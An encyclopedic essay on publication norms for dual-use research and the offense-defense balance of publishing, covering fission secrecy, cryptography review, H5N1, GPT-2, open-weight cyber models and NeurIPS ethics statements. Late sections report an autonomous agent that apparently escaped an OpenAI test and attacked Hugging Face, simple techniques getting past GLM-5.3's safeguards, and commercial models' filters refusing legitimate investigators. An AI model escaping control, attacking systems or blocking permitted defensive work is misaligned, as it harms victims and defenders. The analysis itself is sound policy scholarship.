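# Publication norms for AI research and the offense-defense balance of publishing

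## How sciences have limited publication, and how the question reached AI

A publication norm is a shared expectation or rule about what researchers release, to whom and when. In most of science the norm is to publish everything, including enough of the method for others to repeat the work. Other researchers can then check the result and build on it, and the author gets the credit. Some fields make exceptions for dual-use research, which has legitimate purposes but could also be used to cause harm. A paper on how a virus spreads, for example, may help both a vaccine maker and a terrorist. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this tension the offense-defense balance of knowledge, meaning how much a piece of knowledge helps attackers compared with defenders in a given setting.

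In *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the non-profit Partnership on AI observed that biosecurity and cybersecurity had established procedures for publishing risky results. It said AI researchers had had less time to develop their own because the field had advanced so quickly in a decade.

Researchers and editors have several options between full publication and secrecy. An author can delay a paper until the danger has passed or somebody has prepared a defence. An editor can redact it, printing the conclusion but leaving out the steps that a misuser would need. A laboratory can choose staged release, putting out a model or result in steps and watching for misuse between them. Authors can also give the full version only to vetted people. An AI project has several parts that can be released or withheld separately: the basic insight, the detailed results, the code, the datasets, the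 trained model and any easy-to-use tools built on it. The older sciences have left these decisions to very different people.

### Physicists and uranium fission

In January 1939, news reached New York that physicists in Europe had split the uranium nucleus. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee who had worried about nuclear chain reactions since 1933, wanted to keep further results from Germany. According to *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976), a history based on interviews and the physicists' letters, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, replied "Nuts!" By mid-March, the Columbia group had found that a splitting nucleus releases neutrons, which might split other nuclei. Fermi still thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he gave way to his colleagues and asked *Physical Review* to delay publishing their papers.

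A telegram to Paris then proposed that everybody do the same. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Leading British physicists promised support, but Frédéric Joliot, who headed the Paris team, refused. He had little sympathy with secrecy, and he and his colleagues doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual pact. They also took an American news release to mean that the main facts were already out. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. By then Columbia had given up on the plan too. The French paper prompted scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments.

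After one refusal sank the agreement, American physicists tried again in the spring of 1940, with Europe at war, this time within their own country and through the journals. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin ran a subcommittee on uranium at the National Research Council, an arm of the US National Academy of Sciences. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, describes a voluntary arrangement in which editors sent doubtful papers to Breit, who usually circulated them to the other members and then told the editors whether to print.

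The best evidence of what this secrecy achieved concerns a measurement that Fermi withheld shortly before Breit's committee began its work. It showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons and so could be used in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon incorrectly, abandoned it and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, but never got enough of it. Weart thought that publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war, which is a reasonable guess but can't be tested. Breit's committee also had an easier task than its record suggests. Smyth noted that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, leaving almost no new papers to review.

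In March 1946 John Tate, the editor of *Physical Review*, listed 18 withheld letters and articles and asked senior colleagues whether he should publish them. Many appeared in the April issue, including the two reports of the discovery of plutonium, which had been waiting since early 1941. This account comes from APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024), which draws on the journal's files.

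### Cryptographers and the National Security Agency

The pressure on cryptographers in the 1970s came from the National Security Agency (NSA) rather than from a war. The NSA breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and it feared that open research would make both jobs harder. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society in a letter that papers at its coming symposium might violate arms export law. The agency's director later said that the employee had acted on his own. The symposium went ahead, but some faculty advisers presented their students' papers so that the universities would stand behind them.

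To calm the dispute, the American Council on Education set up a study group in 1980. The group rejected compulsory review and recommended a voluntary system. Authors would send a manuscript to the NSA at the same time as to a journal, and the agency could ask for changes, deletions or delay, explaining its reasons as far as it could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but would remain free to publish regardless of the panel's decision. The only member of the study group to dissent was George Davida, a computer scientist whose invention the government had briefly placed under a secrecy order. He argued that a voluntary system could become the first step to a compulsory one.

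*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in only two, both of which the parties resolved to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, was much more critical and repeated the verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the scheme. The two accounts may both be right, because 46 is a fair number for a field that published fewer than 100 papers a year, but the researchers who objected most could choose not to send theirs. Pierce also doubted how voluntary the system was, since the agency had threatened to enforce restrictive laws if cooperation failed. Those laws were probably the arms export rules, and Justice Department lawyers had already judged it unconstitutional to use them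 against cryptographic publications.

Davida's fear that review would become compulsory had not come true by 1996, when the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* found that the voluntary system was still in effect. The NSA had asked for few changes, and the council saw no lasting chilling effect on academic work. The agency worried that a rare "blockbuster" paper would reach the public before anyone at the NSA had read it.

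Something similar happened in 1989, outside the voluntary scheme. Xerox had shown the government a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle while seeking an export licence for a program. Xerox said the NSA then asked it not to publish the paper, but the NSA said it had no record of a review. Merkle had asked colleagues for comments, and one of them gave a copy to the programmer John Gilmore, who distributed it, according to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a newspaper report from that August. Scientists routinely show drafts to one another, so several copies may be in circulation by the time an official objects.

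### The bird flu papers, and limits on experiments

In 2011, Ron Fouchier's laboratory in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin submitted papers on altered H5N1 bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for people in flu research. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an independent committee that advises the US government, reviewed both papers before publication. The Partnership on AI later treated the NSABB as a model for AI.

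The board first advised that the papers give their general conclusions but omit the details that would let somebody repeat the experiments. The US health department agreed and passed the advice to the authors and to the editors of *Science* and *Nature*, who were free to ignore it. The government's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) also promised a secure way for people with a legitimate need to see the missing details.

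The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised manuscripts and new information, and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority thought that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term, that the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding information could damage the international cooperation on which flu preparedness depends. The minority judged Fouchier's paper "immediately and directly enabling" and doubted that existing surveillance could make much use of it soon.

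Both sides agreed that they critically needed a way to share sensitive findings with selected people. The promised channel did not exist, and most of the officials and scientists involved had concluded that nobody could build one quickly. Michael Osterholm, a board member who had opposed full publication, said afterwards, "I think we punted on this." Without the channel, redaction would have kept the details from everyone, including the health officials who might have used them.

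The Dutch government also required an export permit for Fouchier's manuscript. He applied under protest, and the government granted the permit in April, according to PoultryMed's *Dutch government approve publication of H5N1 study* (2012). *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. Fouchier's institution said the revisions better explained the aims and the virus's properties but did not change the methods or results, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier study reveals changes enabling airborne spread of H5N1* (2012).

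During the dispute, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, also agreed to a moratorium on experiments meant to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals. Unlike a publication norm, which governs knowledge that already exists, a moratorium stops people from producing that knowledge, so it guards against laboratory accidents as well as readers with bad intentions.

The best-known limits on experiments came from the early days of genetic engineering. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* describes how a group of biologists called in open journals in July 1974 for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment that combined DNA from different organisms. A conference at Asilomar, California, refined the ban in 1975 and partly lifted it, according to *Trust in Science*, a later comparison with the debate over gene editing. People often and rightly cite Asilomar as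 a precedent for scientific self-restraint, but the restraint concerned which experiments to do and under what safeguards, so it offers little guidance on what to publish.

### Software flaws

Computer security has the most routine and most open procedure of the four fields. Somebody who finds a flaw in a program tells the company that makes the program, the company writes a fix (a "patch"), and the finder then tells the public. This is called coordinated disclosure, or responsible disclosure. The finder makes the decision, and the flaw itself stays secret, often for only about a month.

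Shevlane and Dafoe explain why disclosing software flaws tends to work. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and users may receive it automatically over the internet. Software also has a constant supply of flaws, and finding one is easier than making a scientific discovery, so an attacker may well find the same flaw independently. This is called counterfactual possession, which means having the knowledge even if nobody publishes it. Keeping a flaw secret therefore protects users less than it seems to, and it leaves defenders unaware of the flaw.

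People trained in this tradition have sometimes applied it in other fields. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. He acknowledged that there was no simple and complete remedy except to stop using master keys. Locksmiths, whose trade keeps such weaknesses secret, accused him of irresponsibility.

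### GPT-2

The AI field had its own argument about publication in 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a family of language models that could write passages of plausible English, but initially held back the weights of the larger versions. Weights are the trained numbers that make a model work, and anyone who has them can run the model without paying to train it. OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, product reviews and comments on news articles. It released the weights in stages and called the policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". The last and largest set came out that November.

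OpenAI took the phrase "responsible disclosure" from computer security, along with the idea of releasing GPT-2 in steps, but the two cases were less alike than the phrase suggests. A software company that hears of a flaw early can use the time to repair it. GPT-2 had no flaw that a company could patch, and the people affected would be a large, scattered public who might one day have to read what the model wrote. The delay still had some value, because it let OpenAI watch for misuse and gave people time to prepare.

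OpenAI's critics also drew on computer security. At the University of Washington, Rowan Zellers and colleagues built Grover, a model designed to write disinformation, because they thought defenders should study what a malicious actor might do. They published the code and the dataset. Shevlane and Dafoe, drawing on an interview with Zellers and his own essay, report three arguments for this: malicious actors would easily build such a model anyway, defenders need to know an attack in order to prepare for it, and "security through obscurity", the hope that a system is safe because outsiders do not know how it works, fails. All three are standard arguments for disclosing software flaws. The Grover team was more cautious than this reasoning required. For several months researchers had to email the team for the larger weights, and then the team released them to everyone. This sequence of vetted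 access and then full release was fairly close to what OpenAI was doing.

Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, at first criticised OpenAI for delaying the release of its language model, on the ground that such models were not dangerous. Later in 2019 his own team published a language model in full and without delay. He now accepted that the models carried dangers, but argued that these were a reason for openness. As in information security, he said, it was "necessary for these tools to be accessible" so that people studying malicious uses could expose them and guard against them. Unlike his first argument, this one depends on defenders gaining more from access than attackers do, and the comparison with information security does not establish that for text generators.

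Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, and that withholding part of the research was therefore futile. Their replication showed that OpenAI's lead would not last once it had announced the result, since two determined students could close the gap. It is weaker evidence about people who lacked their skills or computing power, but those people no longer needed to replicate the model once the students had released theirs.

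Gokaslan also objected to the length of OpenAI's delay. He told Shevlane and Dafoe that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. The comparison works only if AI developers and people who report bugs are waiting for the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe cautioned against assuming this, because misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which tend to be harder to change than code.

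## When a published result helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe thought that people arguing over GPT-2 had borrowed conclusions from computer security without checking whether they held for AI. Their framework lists things to check and covers only the security value of publication, which is the net effect of publishing on harm from misuse. That effect may differ between two papers in the same field, or between two ways of releasing the same paper.

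### What attackers gain

Publishing a result adds little harm if attackers would probably have obtained the knowledge anyway. They might discover it themselves if they have the expertise and equipment, or they might get it from other attackers, so one group's discovery can help many others.

Attackers also have to be able to use the work, an ability Shevlane and Dafoe call absorption and application capacity. An attacker must find a paper, understand it, and supply whatever it leaves out. Some publications contain everything needed to do harm, while others are one ingredient among many that take money and skill to assemble. Attackers can sometimes use defensive research too. For example, they can study the design of a detection system to learn what to avoid.

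Attackers of middling capability gain the most, because the best ones would have found the method without help and the weakest can't use it even with the paper. Shevlane and Dafoe call the range between them the "Goldilocks zone". Its limits depend on what kind of knowledge is published. If only a handful of scientists could have had the idea, even very capable attackers gain from reading it. If the release is a ready-made program for breaking into computers, people with almost no skill gain as well.

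Publishing different parts of an AI project helps different people. A new insight matters most to strong teams that lacked only the idea. Code matters more to weaker teams, since a strong team could write its own from the paper. Model weights help people who could not afford to train the model. A laboratory that publishes its paper but keeps the weights private probably withholds little from a foreign intelligence service and a good deal from a small gang of fraudsters.

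### What defenders gain

Defenders, too, may already have the knowledge or be unable to use it. A warning is valuable when a paper reveals one of a system's many hidden flaws, but redundant when a technology has a single obvious misuse. Shevlane and Dafoe expected large technology companies to do much of the defending against AI misuse. Facebook, for instance, employed many AI researchers, who were more likely than most attackers to reach a paper's insight on their own.

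Publication may also bring in more people to look for a solution, but *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. It draws on papers from several subfields, including speech recognition and large language models, and finds more work on attacking AI systems than on defending them. The amounts need not be equal, but an author who publishes an attack can't assume that somebody else will supply the defence.

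The balance also depends on whether a solution exists. A superficial change may remove some weaknesses, but others are part of how the system works. Some viruses are very hard to vaccinate against, so research on how to make them gives defenders little they can use. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium enrichment centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

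Even a good solution protects only the people it reaches. The owner of a website can change its code once and protect every visitor, but replacing the master-key locks that Matt Blaze showed to be insecure would mean visiting buildings all over the world.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 100 hostile groups want to use a new method. Twenty would discover it on their own, 30 could use it only if someone published it, and 50 could never use it. Each group that uses the method does one unit of harm, and defences arise only after publication. These numbers are invented.

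Suppose 20 groups discover an attack method independently, and each group that has it does one unit of harm. If nobody publishes the method, the total harm is 20 units. If somebody does, 50 groups have it and would do 50 units of harm without any defence. Publishing therefore reduces harm only if the defences stop more than 60% of those 50 units. A software patch that is 90% effective cuts harm from 20 units to 5, while a remedy that is 20% effective, as a public warning might be, raises it to 40.

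If 45 groups would discover the method alone and only 5 need the publication, withholding it leads to 45 units of harm. The threshold falls to 10%, so even the weak remedy makes publication worthwhile. The threshold is the number of groups that need the publication divided by the number that would have the method after publication, which is 30 out of 50 in the first case and 5 out of 50 in the second.

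The example favors publication because it assumes that defenders would do nothing without it. If they would have built the 90% patch anyway, silence in the first case would lead to 2 units of harm and publication to 5. The example also assumes that the patch arrives instantly. If the groups spread their harm evenly over a year and the patch takes six months to reach users, publication leads to 27.5 units of harm, compared with 20 from silence. Telling the software's maker before the public can avoid most of that difference.

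### Why AI misuse may be harder to fix

Shevlane and Dafoe argued that remedies will more often be weak for AI misuse than for software vulnerabilities. AI automates activities that normally take human intelligence, so it can stand in for a person wherever people deal with one another, such as on the telephone, by email or at an online bank. Misuse then exploits the ordinary ways people interact.

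In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the telephone. They exploited people's habit of treating a familiar voice as strong evidence of who is speaking. This habit is useful, and no software update can remove it. Companies could require a second check before transferring money, but each company would have to do so separately. Warning the public about machine-written text is also an imperfect defense, because people who learn to distrust what they read may stop believing true reports too.

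Publishing a model can help defenders build a detector for its output, but attackers can respond by training their systems to evade it. When the Grover team filtered the model's articles through a detector, the ones that got through were harder to detect unless the team also trained the detector on many of them. Detectors are also difficult to deploy. To catch a cloned voice, a telephone company might have to monitor calls, pay for a lot of computing and accept that it would sometimes flag an ordinary conversation as fake.

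Shevlane and Dafoe argued that one should consider all the likely attackers, most of whom have less talent and computing power than, for example, state propaganda agencies. Those agencies may be able to do AI research without help, but many people who could rebuild a model from a paper could not have come up with the idea in it. Shevlane and Dafoe also advised judging a whole line of research, because later work may remove the weakness that makes one model harmless. Critics had said that GPT-2's text was too hard to control to be useful for propaganda, but researchers had already begun to fix that.

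They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases", and that this will happen more often than in computer security. They did not estimate the fraction and supported the claim with examples and reasoning rather than measurements.

The conclusion also does not justify secrecy by itself. It leaves out the general benefits of openness, including scientific progress and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so a paper could have a negative security value and still be worth publishing. It also omits structural effects, such as unemployment or military instability. Accidents and careless use are left out too, though an appendix suggests how to extend the framework to them.

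In a 2020 forum post, *[Link and commentary] The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, an early reader praised the paper but noted that it did not mention global catastrophes. The reader leaned towards mentioning them explicitly in such papers, but concluded that the omission was probably a good choice here because it may have helped the paper reach a wider audience. The omission still matters for anyone applying the framework, because considering the average attacker can mislead when one group could do more damage than all the others together. A commenter worried that people would use such frameworks for box-ticking. The post's writer replied that this one was loose enough to prompt thought, and that even box-ticking might be better than not thinking about risk at all.

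### If others will publish anyway

Researchers often know that another group is close behind them, and may infer that withholding their own result would change nothing. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted researchers to ignore this when deciding whether to publish and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" But they did consider the chance that attackers would discover the method themselves. Treating researchers and attackers differently makes sense if researchers can agree on a norm and attackers can't be expected to follow it.

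If ten laboratories could each publish the method from the first example and only the 20% remedy were available, each could truthfully say that its own paper adds no harm, because the other nine would publish. All ten would then publish, and harm would double from 20 units to 40. The rule is meant to prevent this.

One objection to withholding a result is that a single researcher cannot stop others from publishing it. If nine laboratories publish, the tenth loses the credit and prevents nothing. Szilard's plan to keep fission research secret collapsed in much this way after the Paris team refused to join. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, applied similar reasoning to AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. By his reading, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance no longer believed that anyone could restrict these abilities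 to well-meaning users.

Restraint can give defenders time to prepare even when it can't keep a capability secret. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before anyone could download a comparable model, about five months after the announcement. The figure comes from Anthropic, and some of the flaws may not have been fixed by then, but it suggests the delay was useful.

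The further behind others are, the more time restraint gives defenders. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download. They matched the cyber abilities of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, whereas the gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at 6 to 7 months, using a different index and a newer open model. Defenders can patch a good deal of software in a few months, but people probably won't change how they use the telephone that quickly.

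The objection is also a reason to build institutions. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) points out that biotechnology and computer security already had procedures and institutions to support their decisions to restrict risky work. A journal or conference can require all its authors to follow the same rules, which a single researcher cannot do.

The rule therefore seems right for people writing a norm but too strict for a researcher who knows that a rival's paper will appear next week. Withholding the result would delay attackers by a week and might deprive defenders of a better explanation. The researcher should ask how long the delay would last and whether anybody would use the extra time.

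### What released models have done since

By 2026, open-weight models had become a much larger test of these ideas than GPT-2 was. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, where, under the framework, defenders have their best chance.

GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, ended Anthropic's five-month lead. Z.ai delayed the release of the weights by two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Fasano and colleagues then found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result, but researchers at Epoch AI, an independent group, met no refusals when they used the model to build attacks.

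*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an experiment that exploited the gap between when a software maker publishes a fix and when users receive it. The researchers gave GLM-5.3 only information that was public when each new version of the Firefox browser came out. The model worked out the flaws from the published fixes and built a web page that could steal a file from anyone who visited it. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, after the team had spent more than $100,000 on preparation and tests.

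The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the team reported and Firefox's maker fixed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed. Ament and colleagues made no claim about the overall balance between offense and defense. Even so, their result weakens the best example of safe disclosure, because a patch is defensive knowledge and a freely available model turned it into an attack before it had protected anyone. The team advised software makers to keep fixes private until they can ship them, and to ship them faster.

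Released weights have helped defenders too. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, on their own machines. They worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, without sending stolen passwords to another company.

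Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, called this a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier. He added that the attacking agent appeared to have escaped from a test at OpenAI, so a closed model had caused the incident. The case shows a benefit of open models, though vetted access for investigators might have provided much of it. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models.

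Developers can also choose to release tools that favour defence, as Shevlane and Dafoe suggested. For example, Cisco released open-weight models that search code for vulnerabilities, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Attackers could presumably use them to search for vulnerabilities too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns more generally that work on defensive AI may also speed up offensive AI.

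Evidence about criminals fits the idea that attackers benefit from what others release only if they have the means to use it. In Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026), Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, said that hackers were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open models, which take more expertise and computing power to run. Underground markets are now lowering that barrier by selling AI hacking services. In one recent case, a single hacker used AI agents to automate most of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up a victim's data and demand payment. But the attack was clumsy. An AI may have made up the bitcoin address, and the victim could not have recovered the data.

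Nobody has measured the net effect. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisited his earlier claim that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's model had leaked in April. He had pointed out that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month with little visible change. A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". He largely stood by his view but was "nervous about it", and now expected an expensive change in how companies maintain software. The number of disclosures can't show whether attackers or defenders benefited more, because each disclosure is of a flaw that a defender has found and an attacker might use.

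These results should not be applied to biology, where software-style patches do not exist. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offence currently has the advantage in biology and that AI may increase that advantage.

### Where the framework came from

Scholars of international relations used "offense-defense balance" to describe how easy it is to attack compared with defending, and originally applied the term to one state trying to seize another's territory. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) modeled the attacker's expected success as a function *F(A, D)* of the attacker's investment *A* and the defender's investment *D*. One measure of the balance is *D* divided by the smallest *A* that gives the attacker a chosen level of success, so a larger ratio means an easier attack.

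The offense-defense balance can change as both sides invest more. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's models of invasions and of attacks through undiscovered software flaws, extra investment at first helps attackers, who can concentrate on gaps in a thin defense. Later it helps defenders, who start to cover everything. AI that finds software flaws for both sides could follow the same path, helping attackers before it helps defenders. Shevlane and Dafoe took only the basic comparison between offense and defense from this literature and applied it to a piece of knowledge instead of a weapon.

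Some critics reject the distinction between offense and defense. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, calls the terms "virtually useless for research" in cyber conflict because the same teams and methods serve both purposes. Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* agrees that the skills are similar, but concludes that the advantage depends partly on how well an organisation manages complex technology. The objection is weaker against a framework about publication, which sorts people by how they intend to use the knowledge.

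In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) proposed weighing how much disclosure helps attackers against how much it helps defenders. He started from two slogans that cannot both be true everywhere: "no security through obscurity" and the wartime "loose lips sink ships". In a military setting, disclosure mostly helps attackers. Advocates of open-source software, whose code anyone can read, assume that disclosure mostly helps defenders. Swire also described cases where it helps both sides a great deal and others where it helps neither much. He argued that secrecy often fails in computing because hackers can easily probe a firewall or a popular program again and again and learn from each attempt, which an army attacking a hidden minefield can't do.

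Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. They found that release is often better when society can make more use of the information than terrorists can. Shevlane and Dafoe drew on their work in arguing that it matters whether attackers already have the knowledge and whether openness leads people to find and fix weaknesses.

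Shapiro and Siegel put more emphasis than the later framework on defenders who know about a weakness but would rather not pay to fix it. The owner of a chemical plant, for instance, would bear only part of the cost of a toxic leak, so spends too little on preventing one. Government reports on weak security at nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards. In 2005 US health officials tried unsuccessfully to stop two researchers from publishing a study of how terrorists could poison the milk supply, although the researchers had briefed government and industry months earlier. Shapiro and Siegel observed that the objection made sense only if the officials knew that the dairies had still not fixed the problem.

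## The statements NeurIPS required from authors in 2020

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework helps only researchers who consider misuse, and before 2020 few AI researchers were required to. That year the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest in AI, began to require that each paper include a broader impact statement, a section on the work's possible good and bad effects on society. The rule applied to a large part of the field at once, because AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences rather than in journals, and NeurIPS received more than 9,000 submissions that year.

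### The proposal to change peer review

The requirement closely followed a proposal in *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021), first published as a blog post in March 2018. The group came out of the Future of Computing Academy, part of the Association for Computing Machinery. They complained that papers, grant applications and press releases in computing praised the expected benefits of new work and left out the harms, as if medical researchers wrote about treatments without mentioning side effects.

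Their remedy was for peer reviewers to require authors to address all "reasonable" impacts, good and bad, and to support their claims with evidence. This needed no new institution, since reviewers in many fields could start with the next paper they reviewed. As a first test of what was reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that had received significant media coverage. That test is easy to apply, but it would miss new kinds of misuse that the media had not yet covered.

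Hecht and colleagues expected authors to object that nobody can foresee all the uses of a technology, and replied that researchers already make such predictions whenever they claim their work will benefit society.

They also considered papers likely to do more harm than good, even after allowing for remedies that others might develop. They thought conferences should still publish these if they were open about the harm, but that a researcher who kept choosing such projects should find it harder to get a job or promotion, as a plagiarist does. They also thought reviewers should reject even a useful paper if it left out its risks. One of their examples was a paper on predicting illness from people's social media data that didn't mention the risks to privacy.

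### What authors and reviewers had to do

NeurIPS adopted the statement without this penalty. Authors could put it on extra pages, beyond the eight allowed for the paper itself. NeurIPS (2020) allowed them to write "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or general enough that they foresaw no particular application. The second exemption was odd, because a method with many possible uses may also have many possible misuses.

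The instructions supplied a sentence for theoretical papers: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence." Other authors got a short outline to fill in, which covered a positive impact, a negative impact and the consequences of the system failing. NeurIPS also referred them to the 2018 proposal and to a Centre for the Governance of AI guide whose authors included Shevlane and Dafoe.

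Reviewers then had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed their work's broader impact, answering yes, no or partially. According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), the overall score was a separate question about the paper's scientific contributions. NeurIPS also promised authors that it would not reject a paper solely because of the statement. It gave no reason for this promise, but most reviewers were machine learning specialists and had no agreed standard for judging these statements. About 9% of submissions had no statement, according to the conference chairs' figures in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021). Accepted papers had to include one in the final version.

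### The separate ethics review

The call for papers also contained a stricter rule, that NeurIPS could reject a submission for ethical considerations "regardless of scientific quality or contribution". Ofer quoted this rule in *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to* soon after the call came out. Nanayakkara and colleagues thought it invited confusion alongside the promise to authors that a poor statement would not get a paper rejected. The two rules are compatible, though, because the stricter one covered unethical methods, datasets and applications.

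A reviewer with an ethical concern flagged the paper on the review form. Only flagged papers with strong technical reviews went to a pool of 22 ethics reviewers. Thirteen papers got that far, or about one in 700 submissions. According to the chairs' figures, reproduced in the Computational Complexity blog post *The Ethics Board* (2021), NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Some of the seven needed a thorough rewrite of their broader impact section, and others needed changes such as the removal of a problematic dataset.

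*Examining Responsibility and Deliberation* (2022) states that NeurIPS could not reject a paper solely on ethical grounds in 2020, but the chairs rejected four papers on those grounds. Computational Complexity pointed out that biased data might be a legitimate reason for rejection, but disliking a paper's results would not be. Outsiders could not tell what was wrong with the four papers, so it is impossible to say whether the review kept any dangerous knowledge out of the conference.

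The organisers published much more about the second year. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) describes the reviews as "educational, not prohibitive". Reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions, this time whether or not the paper was likely to be accepted. NeurIPS accepted eight papers on conditions, all of which their authors met, and rejected one. One recurring problem, familiar from computer security, was that authors had attacked a system already in public use without properly warning its operator before publication.

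Reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. In an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two independent committees. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of less than one, so the choices weren't entirely random, but whether a paper was flagged depended largely on which committee read it. The organisers also had to search for words related to surveillance and face generation to find papers that everyone had missed.

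In 2022 the problem was that reviewers flagged too many papers. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) reports that they flagged 419 papers in the main part of the conference, 103 of which had no apparent ethical issue.

### What authors wrote

For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They read the 361 statements of 60 words or fewer and found 185 papers, 10% of all those accepted, whose authors had in effect declined to write one. The rate was 25% for theory papers and 2% for applications papers, so authors mostly used the exemption where NeurIPS had intended.

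Half of the statements had 138 words or fewer. The longest, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. It discussed misuse, fairness and energy use in detail, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions.

Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They called this a crude measure, since an author who mentions healthcare probably means it as a benefit without saying so. The gap would mean little by itself, but Nanayakkara and colleagues found the same leaning toward the positive by reading the statements. Some authors left out negative consequences, and others put a brief caveat at the end.

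Nanayakkara and colleagues read the accepted papers' statements in random order and grouped their contents by theme, stopping after 300 because new ones added little. Efficiency came up in 30% of the statements, bias or fairness in 24% and privacy in 19%. Only 6% discussed effects on the media, such as the fake news that had worried OpenAI a year earlier. Many of the consequences described were technical, and authors often praised a method's efficiency without explaining who would benefit.

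The statements that did mention misuse were often too general to help anyone decide what to release. For example, one team warned that its method, like any other in reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), might have military uses. Another wrote that its improvement to an existing method was "unlikely to facilitate misuse of technology which is already available to anyone". This is an argument from counterfactual possession, but it ignores the possibility that the improvement itself would help a misuser.

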